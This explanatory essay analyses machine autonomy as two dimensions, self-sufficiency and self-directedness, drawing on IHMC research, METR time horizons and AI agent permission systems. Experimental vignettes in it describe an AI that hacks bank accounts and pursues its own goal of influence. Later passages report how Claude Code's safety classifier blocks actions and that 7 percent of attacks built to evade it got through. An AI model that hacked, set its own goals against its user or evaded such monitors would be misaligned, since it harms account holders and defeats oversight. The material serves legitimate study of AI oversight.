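# Self-Sufficiency and Self-Directedness as Two Dimensions of Machine Autonomy

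## What is meant by the autonomy of a machine

In ordinary speech, a machine is autonomous when it works by itself. Engineers use the word for robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars, spacecraft and software, and it covers both how much a machine can do without help and how much freedom people give it to choose its own actions. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) call the ability self-sufficiency and the freedom self-directedness. They argue that putting both on one scale of autonomy misleads designers, and that a more autonomous machine needs more coordination with the people around it, not less.

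The argument belongs to the study of automation. Automating a function means giving a machine, now usually a computer, a task that a person used to do. Some writers use "automation" only for fixed routines and "autonomy" for machines that in some sense govern themselves. The IHMC papers don't distinguish the two terms sharply, and they use "levels of autonomy" for what older papers called "levels of automation".

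Human factors research, also called ergonomics, studies how people and the other parts of a system interact. *What is ergonomics?*, from the Federation of European Ergonomics Societies (FEES), gives the official definition, which the Council of the International Ergonomics Association adopted in August 2000. The definition covers both a science and a profession, whose members design tasks, products and workplaces to suit people's needs, abilities and limitations. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes the aim as reducing human error and increasing productivity, safety and comfort.

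*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) traces the field to about the time of the First World War, when industrial designers began to take the operator into account. During and just after the Second World War, researchers turned to automation. They listed the general strengths and weaknesses of people and machines, hoping to decide from these which functions to assign to each, an approach known as function allocation. But a person or a machine may suit a task at one moment and not at the next, so later researchers let the division of work change while the work went on, which they called adaptive allocation or adjustable autonomy. The IHMC group worked on adjustable autonomy for years, and its distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness grew out of that work.

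IHMC is a not-for-profit research institute in Pensacola. Kenneth Ford and Alberto Cañas founded it at the University of West Florida in 1990, and according to 850 Business Magazine's *Pensacola's Institute for Human and Machine Cognition*, the Florida Legislature had made it an independent member of the state university system by 2004. Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich wrote there on teamwork between people and software. According to the University of West Florida's *Dr. Robert Hoffman*, Hoffman works on cognitive systems engineering, the design of technology around the mental work people do with it. Matthew Johnson, a former naval aviator, has been at the institute since 2002. *Dr Matthew Johnson*, a profile by DARPA, the American military's research agency, attributes the idea of coactive design to Johnson's doctoral thesis at Delft in the Netherlands. Several of the papers also have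 outside authors, including David Woods of Ohio State University and Catholijn Jonker and Birna van Riemsdijk of Delft.

### One word, two senses

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and everyday usage has taken this idea of self-government in two directions. The French call a person *autonome* who can live independently, such as an old man who still shops, cooks and washes for himself. An "autonomous region" is a political district that is free of outside control. A broken hip would end the old man's autonomy even if nobody had forbidden him anything. The region may live on subsidies for decades and remain autonomous, but it would lose its autonomy if the capital took control by decree, even if its farms and workshops went on as before.

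A machine's self-sufficiency is how far it can do a given task in a given situation without help, and its self-directedness is how free it is from outside control over what it does.

IHMC researchers have defined self-sufficiency in two slightly different ways. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) defines it as the degree to which an entity *operates* without outside help. Two years later, Bradshaw and colleagues defined it as the *capability* of an entity to take care of itself. The later definition is better because, under the earlier one, a machine would lose its self-sufficiency whenever engineers steered its every step, even if it could have managed alone. The distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness would then start to disappear.

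Johnson and colleagues illustrate each sense with a familiar machine. The Roomba, a disc-shaped household robot, illustrates self-sufficiency because it can vacuum a room without assistance, though within that one small job it also has a good deal of self-directedness, since nobody steers it around the furniture. The Mars rover is the clearer example, and it illustrates self-directedness by lacking it. The early rovers had advanced capabilities for acting on their own, but NASA feared an expensive failure, so it left these capabilities partly unused and had a sizeable team of engineers manage the vehicles in detail. Using a single word for both senses would have hidden the fact that the rovers had the ability to act on their own but not the freedom to do so.

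Specialists also use the word in different senses. Bradshaw and colleagues compare two chapters from a 2002 volume on the autonomy of software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so that an agent has more of it the more independent it is of its physical environment or its social group. Michael Luck and two co-authors found such relative measures unsatisfying and proposed that an agent is autonomous if it generates its own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues classify the first view as self-directedness and the second as self-sufficiency. Arguably the reverse is true, at least in part, since independence of the physical environment sounds like managing without help, and choosing one's own goals sounds like freedom. The example supports separating the two senses, but it also suggests that they are harder to tell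 apart in practice than in the cases of the old man and the region.

### Joint activity and interdependence

The thesis about coordination relies on two further concepts, joint activity and interdependence. Joint activity is work in which what each party does depends on what the other does, over a sustained series of actions. The IHMC group took the idea from Herbert Clark's 1996 work in linguistics, which treats conversation as something people do together rather than as individual acts done in turn. Interdependence is the set of relationships that the parties to a joint activity use to manage the ways they need each other or can help each other.

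*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) uses the case of a blind person and a guide dog to explain how these relationships arise. The person cannot see, and therefore lacks part of the capacity for getting about alone. (Capacity here means everything someone needs to do an activity competently without others: knowledge, skills, abilities, and resources such as time or energy.) A guide dog can lead the way, but someone must then control where the dog goes. That requirement did not exist before the dog came, and it would vanish if the person no longer needed the dog. A relationship formed to meet one need creates a new need, which may call for a further relationship, so the designer of such an arrangement cannot quite treat each dependency separately.

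Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as "complementary relationships" that manage two kinds of dependency. Hard dependencies, such as a blind person's need for guidance, must be met for the activity to go ahead. Soft dependencies are opportunities to do the job better, so interdependence involves more than two parties each lacking something. In 2011, Johnson and colleagues gave examples of soft dependencies, such as a teammate mentioning that he is running late, warning you to watch your step, or remarking that it has started to rain. They suspect that this kind of optional help is what separates great teams from good ones. This matters for autonomy because a machine can be wholly self-sufficient at its task, with no hard dependencies left, and still do better work with some help from a person, or leave the person worse off by failing to give a warning.

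Coactive design starts from interdependence. Designers ask early on who will need what from whom, and use the answers to decide what the machine should be able to do alone. The "co-" stands for the two or more parties involved, and "coactive" for the way each party's actions constrain the others'. Coactive design differs from the older practice of dividing a job into tasks and assigning each one to a person or a machine.

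### From adjustable autonomy to coactive design

The distinction between the two senses goes back to a 2004 chapter by Bradshaw and colleagues, *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, which treats autonomy as having more than one dimension. People who adjust a machine's autonomy while it works need to know whether they are changing what it is able to do or what it is permitted to do. The later papers cite the chapter both for the two everyday senses and for two dimensions, a descriptive one covering the machine's inherent capabilities and a prescriptive one covering the rules and authority under which it acts.

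Two 2011 articles by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* and *The fundamental principle of coactive design*, moved the emphasis from autonomy to interdependence. Their principle is that designers should work out the possible interdependencies in a group of people and agents and use them to decide how to build the agents, including which capabilities for autonomy each one gets.

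Johnson and colleagues illustrate the change of emphasis with the history of unmanned aircraft. Developers first had to make the craft fly stably and follow waypoints, which is a matter of self-sufficiency. Once the craft could do so reliably, the question became what an operator was willing to let it do, which is a matter of self-directedness. The goal then became to have several craft work as a team with their operators, and neither notion was enough. Johnson and colleagues call this a natural maturation from dependence through independence to interdependence, and expect any sophisticated automation to develop the same way. One technology is weak evidence for so general a pattern, but the sequence does show why they regard some independence as a precondition of interdependence and not as its opposite.

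The 2013 article, by Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods, is the most polemical of the series and states the two senses most sharply. It was prompted by a July 2012 report on the role of autonomy in military systems, from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Like *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, it appeared in the magazine's Human-Centered Computing department, edited by Hoffman, Bradshaw and Ford. Both are essays that reason from examples and earlier research and report no new experiments. *Coactive Design*, published in 2014, is longer and more technical, with more careful definitions, a method for designers, and results from a robotics competition.

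### The claims at issue

What the group asserts comes down to three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

A machine may be able to do a job without being free to do it, as with the rovers, or free to do a job it is unable to do. Bradshaw and colleagues write that human-machine systems involve "a dynamic balance of self-sufficiency and self-directedness". Most of the practical interest is in how often the two differ and what problems result, which are empirical questions.

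Single scales of autonomy descend from a ten-step table, running from full human control to full machine control, that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for underwater robots. The objection to such scales is that they have no proper place for a machine that is high in self-sufficiency and low in self-directedness, or the reverse. The strength of this objection depends on how often the two dimensions diverge. A shop can sell shirts in one range of sizes, even though height and girth are different things, because they mostly go together. Similarly, if operators tended to give machines freedom in proportion to their ability, a single number would lose little information, and the case against it would have to rest on other grounds.

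IHMC also claims that more autonomy raises the need for coordination with people. This does not follow from the other two claims, since it could be true if autonomy were one thing and false if it were two. Sheridan and Verplank, whose table the group criticizes, had already expected that as computer control grew more sophisticated "the need for improved man-computer interaction will increase, not diminish". Bradshaw and colleagues concede that there is a good case for keeping people out as far as possible in some jobs, such as parts of industrial manufacturing. Elsewhere, they write, greater autonomy requires different kinds of human expertise and "not always fewer humans".

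That claim is more modest than it may appear, and much depends on what "need for coordination" means. It could mean that people will spend more hours dealing with the machine, or that they will deal with it less often but need more skill and better information when they do. If a machine ran for a week and then needed its operator to answer one very difficult question, that would count against the claim in the first sense and for it in the second.

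## Self-sufficiency, or what a machine can do unaided

A machine that runs for a week before its operator has to step in is not necessarily self-sufficient, because it may have done the job badly all week. The IHMC group's 2004 chapter on adjustable autonomy describes the ability to manage alone in terms of sets of actions, and its 2014 paper on coactive design describes it in terms of capacity and dependence.

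### Potential, possible and performable actions

The 2004 chapter sorts actions into nested sets. The widest set, potential actions, contains every action in the vocabulary that designers and software use to reason about the work. Possible actions are the potential actions that someone or something could plausibly carry out in the present circumstances. Performable actions are the possible actions that a particular agent can carry out with its own knowledge and skills and the resources it has at the time.

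Suppose a household robot's vocabulary of actions includes fetching a can of soda. If there is no soda in the house, fetching a can is a potential action but not a possible one for anyone. With soda in the refrigerator, the action becomes possible, and the robot can perform it if it can find the kitchen, open the refrigerator door and grip the can. A second robot without an arm has the same potential and possible actions in that kitchen but can perform fewer of them. An empty refrigerator and a missing arm both prevent the robot from delivering soda, but buying soda fixes only the first problem, while the second requires an engineer to modify the robot.

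A machine's self-sufficiency is the range of actions it can perform, whether or not people permit or oblige it to perform them. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, similarly treats autonomy itself as the set of algorithms an agent can perform with its body and computing power. It adds a notion of success potential, which is useful because a list of performable actions does not show how often the machine succeeds at each one.

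### Capacity, dependence and independence

Johnson and colleagues' 2014 paper defines dependence and independence by the capacity an activity requires. In a given context, an entity is dependent if it lacks some of that capacity and independent if it has all of it.

Their example is also a robot that delivers a soda. It needs the skills to plan a path to the refrigerator, avoid obstacles on the way, open the door and pick up the can. It also needs to know that the refrigerator contains soda, where the refrigerator is, its own location, and how to recognize the right can. A robot with all these skills and knowledge may still be dependent because its battery is too low for the trip, or because it is too slow to bring the can in under 30 seconds when the job demands that.

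A machine can be dependent in this way with nobody else present, whereas interdependence requires at least two parties. A robot with a flat battery in an empty house is dependent, even though no one is there to recharge it.

The definition calls the components of capacity "inherent", which fits skills better than it fits resources. A battery's charge changes by the hour, and the 30-second limit comes from the person waiting. Elsewhere in the paper, Johnson and colleagues write that the interaction between a robot and its environment determines all aspects of capacity. This account is better because it explains why the same soda robot becomes dependent when its owner grows impatient.

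Independence is also all or nothing, whereas self-sufficiency comes in degrees. One way to reconcile them is to count the contexts in which a machine is independent. A robot that can fetch the soda by day and by night, on carpet and on tile, is more self-sufficient than one that can do so only on tile by day, though both are fully independent in that setting. Reliability is harder to fit in because the definition sets no threshold for performing "competently", so a robot that drops one can in ten may or may not qualify.

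### The same machine in another place

A home thermostat shows how much self-sufficiency depends on the situation. Bradshaw and colleagues credit it with "an admirable degree of self-sufficiency and self-directedness" at its small task, at least until it goes out of calibration. But manufacturers do not build it to measure outdoor temperatures in Antarctica, and the same device would not be self-sufficient there.

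Engineers build every machine for an assumed set of tasks and conditions, which Bradshaw and colleagues call its competence envelope. Software can work well without supervision inside the envelope and fail badly just outside it. They warn that managers who think of autonomy as a property of the machine will not ask where the envelope ends.

A machine's self-sufficiency depends on the task as well as the place. In the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars, the vehicles had to navigate a course without human help. Several unsuccessful entries could follow the road but not deal with traffic. Johnson and colleagues point out that one might call such a car semiautonomous, but the label means only that the car could not do everything. If the task were to follow an empty road, the same car would be fully autonomous. A car that completed the whole course might still be far from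 autonomous at fetching groceries from the store.

### The grain-size argument

Johnson and colleagues note that virtually any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined at a fine enough grain, that is, as a small enough piece of work. A toaster, for example, is fully autonomous at switching itself off. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. Much of what a Navy SEAL team does is beyond any one member, even though a SEAL seems a model of autonomy.

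A machine can go from fully autonomous to not autonomous at all when only its task changes. The bare statement "this car is autonomous" therefore reflects only somebody's choice of task, but the statement that this car can follow an empty road in daylight without help is true or false, and a test drive can settle which. Solubility also depends on conditions and is still a meaningful notion. Table salt dissolves in water but hardly at all in cooking oil, so chemists name the solvent and the temperature. Johnson and colleagues reach much the same position when they call autonomy a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation.

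The argument keeps some force about which task to name, because a manufacturer can divide the work in a way that makes its product look more autonomous. The natural safeguard is to start from the job somebody wants done. A passenger who wants to get across town, traffic included, gets little use from a car that is fully autonomous only on empty stretches of road, because somebody has to notice where each stretch ends and take over. Dividing a job into pieces that a machine can manage creates the work of joining them, which was not a separate task when one driver did everything.

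Comparing what two machines can do does not always show which is more self-sufficient. If one car can do everything that another can and more, it is the more self-sufficient. A thermostat and a robot vacuum cleaner cannot be ranked this way, because each can do something that the other cannot. Sets of performable actions therefore give only a partial ordering, in which some pairs have no ranking. To rank every machine against every other, one must also decide how much each task counts.

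### An older use of the term

A machine doesn't have to choose a task if one task, such as staying in working order, matters above all others. Before the IHMC papers, roboticists used "self-sufficiency" in roughly this sense. David McFarland, a researcher in animal behavior, wrote a memo called "Autonomy and self-sufficiency in robots" at the Free University of Brussels in 1992. A chapter with the same title appeared in Steels and Brooks's edited volume *The Artificial Life Route to Artificial Intelligence* (1995). The two terms therefore appeared together at least twelve years before the 2004 chapter.

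McFarland modeled self-sufficiency on animals, which have to find their own food. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, studied machines that alternate between working and refueling and cannot do both at once. The textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, by Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, illustrates the problem with a robot that collects empty soda cans. If it stays at its charging station too long, the cans pile up until it could never clear them, even by working every spare minute. This is an irrecoverable deficit, and Pfeifer and Scheier call an agent self-sufficient if it can avoid such deficits. By this definition, a robot that runs off a power cable is not self-sufficient.

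In *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* (1999), Kelly, Holland and colleagues, including McFarland, described a project to build robots that would live on farmland, catch slugs and ferment them into biogas for their own generators. The project aimed for self-sufficiency in both energy and information. They wrote that nearly all mobile robots of the time needed people to supply at least one of the two.

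This older sense partly overlaps with IHMC's. Energy counts in both, since the soda robot's battery charge is part of its capacity. But IHMC researchers ask whether a machine can do a given task now, while researchers in McFarland's tradition ask whether it can keep itself going over a long period. When Bradshaw and colleagues speak of an entity taking care of itself, they have in mind the man who still shops and cooks for himself, and he is closer to McFarland's animals than to the soda robot.

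The IHMC group counts self-sufficiency as one sense of autonomy, but Wawerla's *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (2010) opposes the two terms. It takes from McFarland the idea that an agent is autonomous when outsiders cannot learn enough about it to control it, and defines a self-sufficient agent as one that meets its demand for all essential resources at every moment, over an extended period, in a given environment. By this definition, a solar-powered robot in the arctic summer is trivially self-sufficient, while a person on Mars without a spacesuit is not. The Mars rovers qualify because they gather their own solar power, though they move only on orders from Pasadena. The IHMC group also treats the rovers as more self-sufficient than self-directed, but because of what they could do unaided, not because of their power supply. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) report that in engineering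 "autonomy" often simply means a machine's self-sufficiency in achieving something, which is closer to the IHMC group's usage than to Wawerla's.

### Measuring the unaided ability of AI agents

An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, is nowhere near self-sufficient in McFarland's sense. It runs in data centers that people power, cool and pay for. Researchers instead measure how well it performs tasks unaided, and the best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. To make different tasks comparable, METR rates each one by the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

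METR has people with the right expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks alone. Agents usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR can fit a curve and find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which is called the agent's time horizon. METR's first estimates, published in March 2025, ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

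The newest estimates come from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

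The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The test set has few long tasks, and for many of them METR has had to estimate the human time rather than measure it. Cotra gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

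The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for the AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

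Even a perfectly accurate horizon would differ from self-sufficiency in the IHMC sense. It is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, and a robot that dropped every second can would not be considered competent at fetching soda. Someone also has to check which results are good, which may be a large job for a week's work. A stricter threshold would give a shorter horizon. The horizon also leaves out resources. In METR's first tests the models had no time limit and a generous allowance of text to process, so the soda robot's problems of charge and speed did not arise. A horizon of a week refers to how long the task takes a person, and the agent may take an hour or a month.

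The choice of tasks matters most. METR's update added more open-ended tasks, in which success depends on judgment and a computer cannot simply check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Like the cars that could follow the road but not handle traffic, the models can do part of the work unaided. They can do a week of programming if somebody has already decided what to program and how to tell whether it works, but for many jobs those decisions are the harder part.

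## Self-directedness, or what a machine is free to do

Before a company lets a coding agent work on its software, someone decides which files the agent may change and whether it must ask before deleting anything. These decisions affect the agent's self-directedness, its freedom from outside control, but not its skill.

### Permissions and obligations

In a 2004 chapter on adjustable autonomy, the IHMC group calls self-directedness the prescriptive dimension because it depends on rules about what a machine may do and must do. A positive permission allows an action, and a negative permission forbids it. A positive obligation requires an action, and a negative obligation waives a requirement that would otherwise apply.

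Suppose the owner of the soda-fetching robot allows it to open the refrigerator, which is a positive permission, and forbids it to open the liquor cabinet, which is a negative permission. The owner also requires the robot to knock before entering a bedroom, which is a positive obligation, and waives that requirement while the smoke alarm is sounding, which is a negative obligation. The robot may still knock during a fire, because a negative obligation removes a requirement without forbidding the action.

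A machine is free with respect to an action when the rules let it either act or refrain. If the owner requires a soda at noon and forbids everything else, the robot has permission to do one thing but no freedom, even if it can do that thing perfectly and without help. A new permission therefore tends to make a machine more self-directed, though it doesn't add to the actions the machine can perform. A new obligation tends to make it less self-directed, to a degree that depends on the wording. For example, "Bring me something cold by noon" still leaves the robot to choose the drink and the time.

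No set of rules covers every case, so a robot's freedom depends heavily on the default. With the same written list of rules, it is much freer if it may do whatever nobody has forbidden than if it may do only what somebody has allowed. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft that proposes a standard way to describe the AI agents banks use, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) would have each bank list both the permitted and the prohibited classes of action. They distinguish twelve classes, graded mainly by how hard an action is to undo, from reading records to moving funds to creating further agents. An agent can be almost free of supervision and still be allowed to do very little. On that scale alone, they rate an agent that reads files with nobody watching as a lower risk than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with a click.

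The 2004 chapter also distinguishes rules that an authority imposes from rules that the parties accept by agreement, which bind them for as long as the agreement lasts. Both constrain a machine equally while in force, but they begin and end differently, because an agreement requires a party that could have refused. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe make a similar distinction in *Autonomy*, a chapter that the IHMC group discusses as an example of a rival definition. Someone who wants a colleague's help with a paper has to persuade him, and he may refuse, but nobody has to persuade a cup to hold tea. Luck and his co-authors conclude that an agent keeps its autonomy if it accepts supervision because doing so serves its own interests. By the IHMC definition, the agent has chosen to give up some self-directedness. The distinction rarely applies to most machines now in use, because the person who changes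 an agent's settings does not bargain with it.

### Interference, means and goals

"Freedom from outside control" can mean three things. A machine may be free from interference, meaning nobody stops or corrects it while it works. It may be free to choose its means, meaning it decides how to reach a goal somebody else has set. Or it may be free to choose its goals. A home thermostat has only freedom from interference, because its owner picks the temperature and its maker fixed the method, but nobody intervenes while it runs.

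Judging self-directedness by freedom from interference, choice of means, or choice of goals can lead to opposite verdicts on the same machine. Johnson and colleagues describe a computer that, at a person's request, gathers the options, selects one, tells the person in plenty of time to stop it, and then acts. They point out that one could call it fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it does all of the task work, but that it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because the work is completely subject to human direction and initiative. Yet the computer selects the action, so it has a good deal of self-directedness if the term means choice of means. The judgment that it has none is right only if interference and goals are what count.

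Whether something is a means or a goal also depends on the point of view. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to go to the airport has set the goal and left the route to the driver. But if the passenger is flying to Lisbon to visit a daughter, the airport is a means for the passenger. Similarly, any machine given a broad goal has to set narrower goals for itself as means to it. To set its own goals in a further sense, a machine would need a highest-level goal that nobody gave it.

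### Where does goal-setting belong?

Luck and colleagues defend this sense of autonomy. They describe anything in the world by its attributes, capabilities, goals and motivations. Something with capabilities but no goals is an object. An object with goals is an agent, even if the goals are somebody else's, so a knife becomes an agent when a diner uses it to cut steak. An agent that also has motivations is an autonomous agent. A robot that rivets panels onto an aircraft is an agent, and would become autonomous if it had motivations such as hunger and achievement.

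Luck and colleagues use motivations to stop a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, there would be no first goal, so some agents must generate goals from something that is not a goal. Their example is greed, which doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about but can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. They ignore degrees of goal generation, so on their account an agent is either autonomous or not, depending on whether it can generate its own goals.

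Bradshaw and colleagues count this view as self-sufficiency because it describes the machine in absolute terms. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite both works but count goal generation as part of self-directedness. Their experiments vary self-directedness, which they take to mean that a machine is free from outside control and generates its own goals and means.

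Carro and Lagnado's reading fits the definitions better. In Luck and colleagues' scheme, capabilities and motivations are separate sets, and only motivations make an agent autonomous. Learning new skills would therefore make a riveting robot more self-sufficient but no more autonomous. Luck and colleagues also deny that autonomy is independence. An agent that needs help to reach a goal keeps its autonomy in their sense, but by the IHMC definition it is not self-sufficient at that task. The reason Bradshaw and colleagues give is also weak, because they themselves insist that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation, so an absolute notion fits it no better than it fits freedom.

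The IHMC classification still has some merit, because generating goals takes a mechanism inside the machine, and having that mechanism is an ability. A robot might form its own goals while its supervisors forbid it to act on any of them. Luck and colleagues would still call it autonomous, since they hold that nobody can control autonomy in this strong sense from outside, and that designers can only shape it by choosing the agent's motivations. By the IHMC definitions, the robot has an ability that it is not free to use, much like the early Mars rovers. So the mechanism belongs with self-sufficiency, and the freedom to act on the goals it generates belongs with self-directedness. When people say that a machine "sets its own goals", they usually mean that it acts on them, which favors Carro and Lagnado.

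The other half of the IHMC example puts Brainov and Hexmoor's view under self-directedness, and this mostly fits. According to Luck and colleagues, Brainov and Hexmoor distinguish autonomy from the user, from the environment, and from the group, where autonomy from the group is how free an agent is from interference by others. Autonomy from the user and from the group are clearly matters of freedom, and only autonomy from the environment seems to be about managing without help.

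### An experiment on who sets the goal

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies of whom people hold responsible when an AI system does harm. The second varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the method. Participants from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank and causes losses of millions of dollars. In the first version, a user tells the AI to make money quickly by hacking accounts at that bank. In the second, he asks it only to make money quickly, and the AI decides that hacking is the best way. In the third, he mentions that he has political ambitions and hopes to raise campaign funds, and the AI infers that money would increase its own influence and sets out to get it. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was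 to blame.

| Who chose | Cause: AI | Cause: human | Blame: AI | Blame: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human set the goal and the means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Human set the goal, AI picked the means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI set the goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Letting the AI choose the means raised its causal rating by about 17 points and lowered the user's by about 31. Letting it choose the goal as well changed each rating by at most 3 points, and neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.78 for the AI and 0.64 for the user).

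The result is weaker evidence about goals than it seems. With about 54 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation, or about 14 points for the AI's causal rating and 17 for the human's, so it could have missed a modest effect. The stories also differ in more than who chose what. The user who orders the hack is malicious and the one who asks for money is not, so part of the fall in the human's rating may reflect his innocence rather than the AI's freedom. In the third version the user only talks about his plans, yet participants gave him 48 points out of 100 for causing the losses. Either they thought some human must have been involved, or many of them chose the middle of the scale. The problem of the taxi passenger also arises here. The AI that wants influence treats money as a means to it and hacking as a means to money, so whether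 it has chosen a new goal or a longer chain of means depends partly on how we describe it.

Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 participants, but the groups they analyzed had 54, 56 and 52 members, a total of 162. Dropouts can't explain this, because they would make the total smaller. The tests that compare the groups are consistent with 162 participants. But the test within the first group has 54 degrees of freedom, which implies 55 participants rather than 54, and the means it uses differ slightly from those in the comparison between groups. The discrepancy is a handful of people at most and could not produce or remove a shift of 31 points, though it suggests some carelessness in the record-keeping.

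Their third study reversed the roles, so that an AI told a man to hack the bank and he did it. Earlier, an AI that followed such an order had received a lower causal rating than the human who gave it. The man who followed the order was rated in the low 80s, against about 56 for the AI that gave it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assume a human could have refused, but see an AI that carries out an order as closer to being compelled. Participants applied the distinction between an accepted rule and an imposed one, and treated the man as having agreed to the order.

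### Nominal and actual freedom

In the bank stories, the AI broke into accounts without permission. Rules and settings determine only a machine's nominal freedom. Its actual freedom depends on how much control people and safeguards exercise over it in practice, and can be greater or less than its nominal freedom. An agent may have permission to use a website that the company's firewall blocks. Conversely, Hsu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose policy allows an agent only to read data, although its credentials also let it write.

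An agent's actual freedom tends to differ from its configured freedom when a person must approve its actions. Hsu and colleagues propose five tiers of autonomy for agents. In one tier, an agent carries out multi-step tasks but a person approves every important action. In the next tier up, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A bank cannot place an agent in the more restricted tier just by switching on an approval step. The logs have to show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals reflexively, Hsu and colleagues put the agent in the freer tier regardless of its configuration. They also suggest that the bank test reviewers directly by occasionally inserting harmless but materially wrong proposals and counting how many they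 catch. The tier system is a draft that no regulator has adopted, but it shows that an agent's actual freedom can be measured.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can change the agent's freedom with a keystroke. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* defines a permission mode as the set of actions the agent can take without asking first. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the terms of the 2004 chapter, it has an obligation to ask, and its permission to act depends on the answer. Auto mode waives most of that obligation, and a second AI model, called the classifier, checks each action instead of the user.

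According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and small-team plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026, unless the user had already set a different default. In this mode, a classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. Some prohibitions apply even when the user wants the action. For example, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

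Anthropic's figures suggest that the agent is freer only in some respects in auto mode, where no human approves its actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, so requiring their approval left the agent free to run it about six times in seven. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' low refusal rate is less surprising given that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of the requests they see.

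Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose code was at risk. Anthropic's evidence from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In a test by the evaluation company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7 percent of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

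If the figures are even roughly right, the change of mode left the agent freer from interruption but less free to do damage. It would be misleading to call this an increase or a decrease in self-directedness. Like the abilities of the thermostat and the vacuum cleaner, the two modes cannot be ranked, because each leaves the agent free to do something that the other prevents.

### Is freedom a property of the machine?

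One might object that a machine's freedom is not a fact about the machine, because people grant it and can take it away. Bradshaw and colleagues come close to this position when they write that only people decide how authority passes to machines, and that autonomy is not a discrete property of a work system. Practice with AI agents seems to support this view. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the harness, the software that surrounds a language model and turns it into an agent, and describes the level of autonomy as a harness setting that operators can adjust for each task, tool and organization. The same agent can work under strict rules in one company and loose ones in another without any change to the model. If self-directedness is only a setting, it seems odd to call it a dimension of *machine* autonomy.

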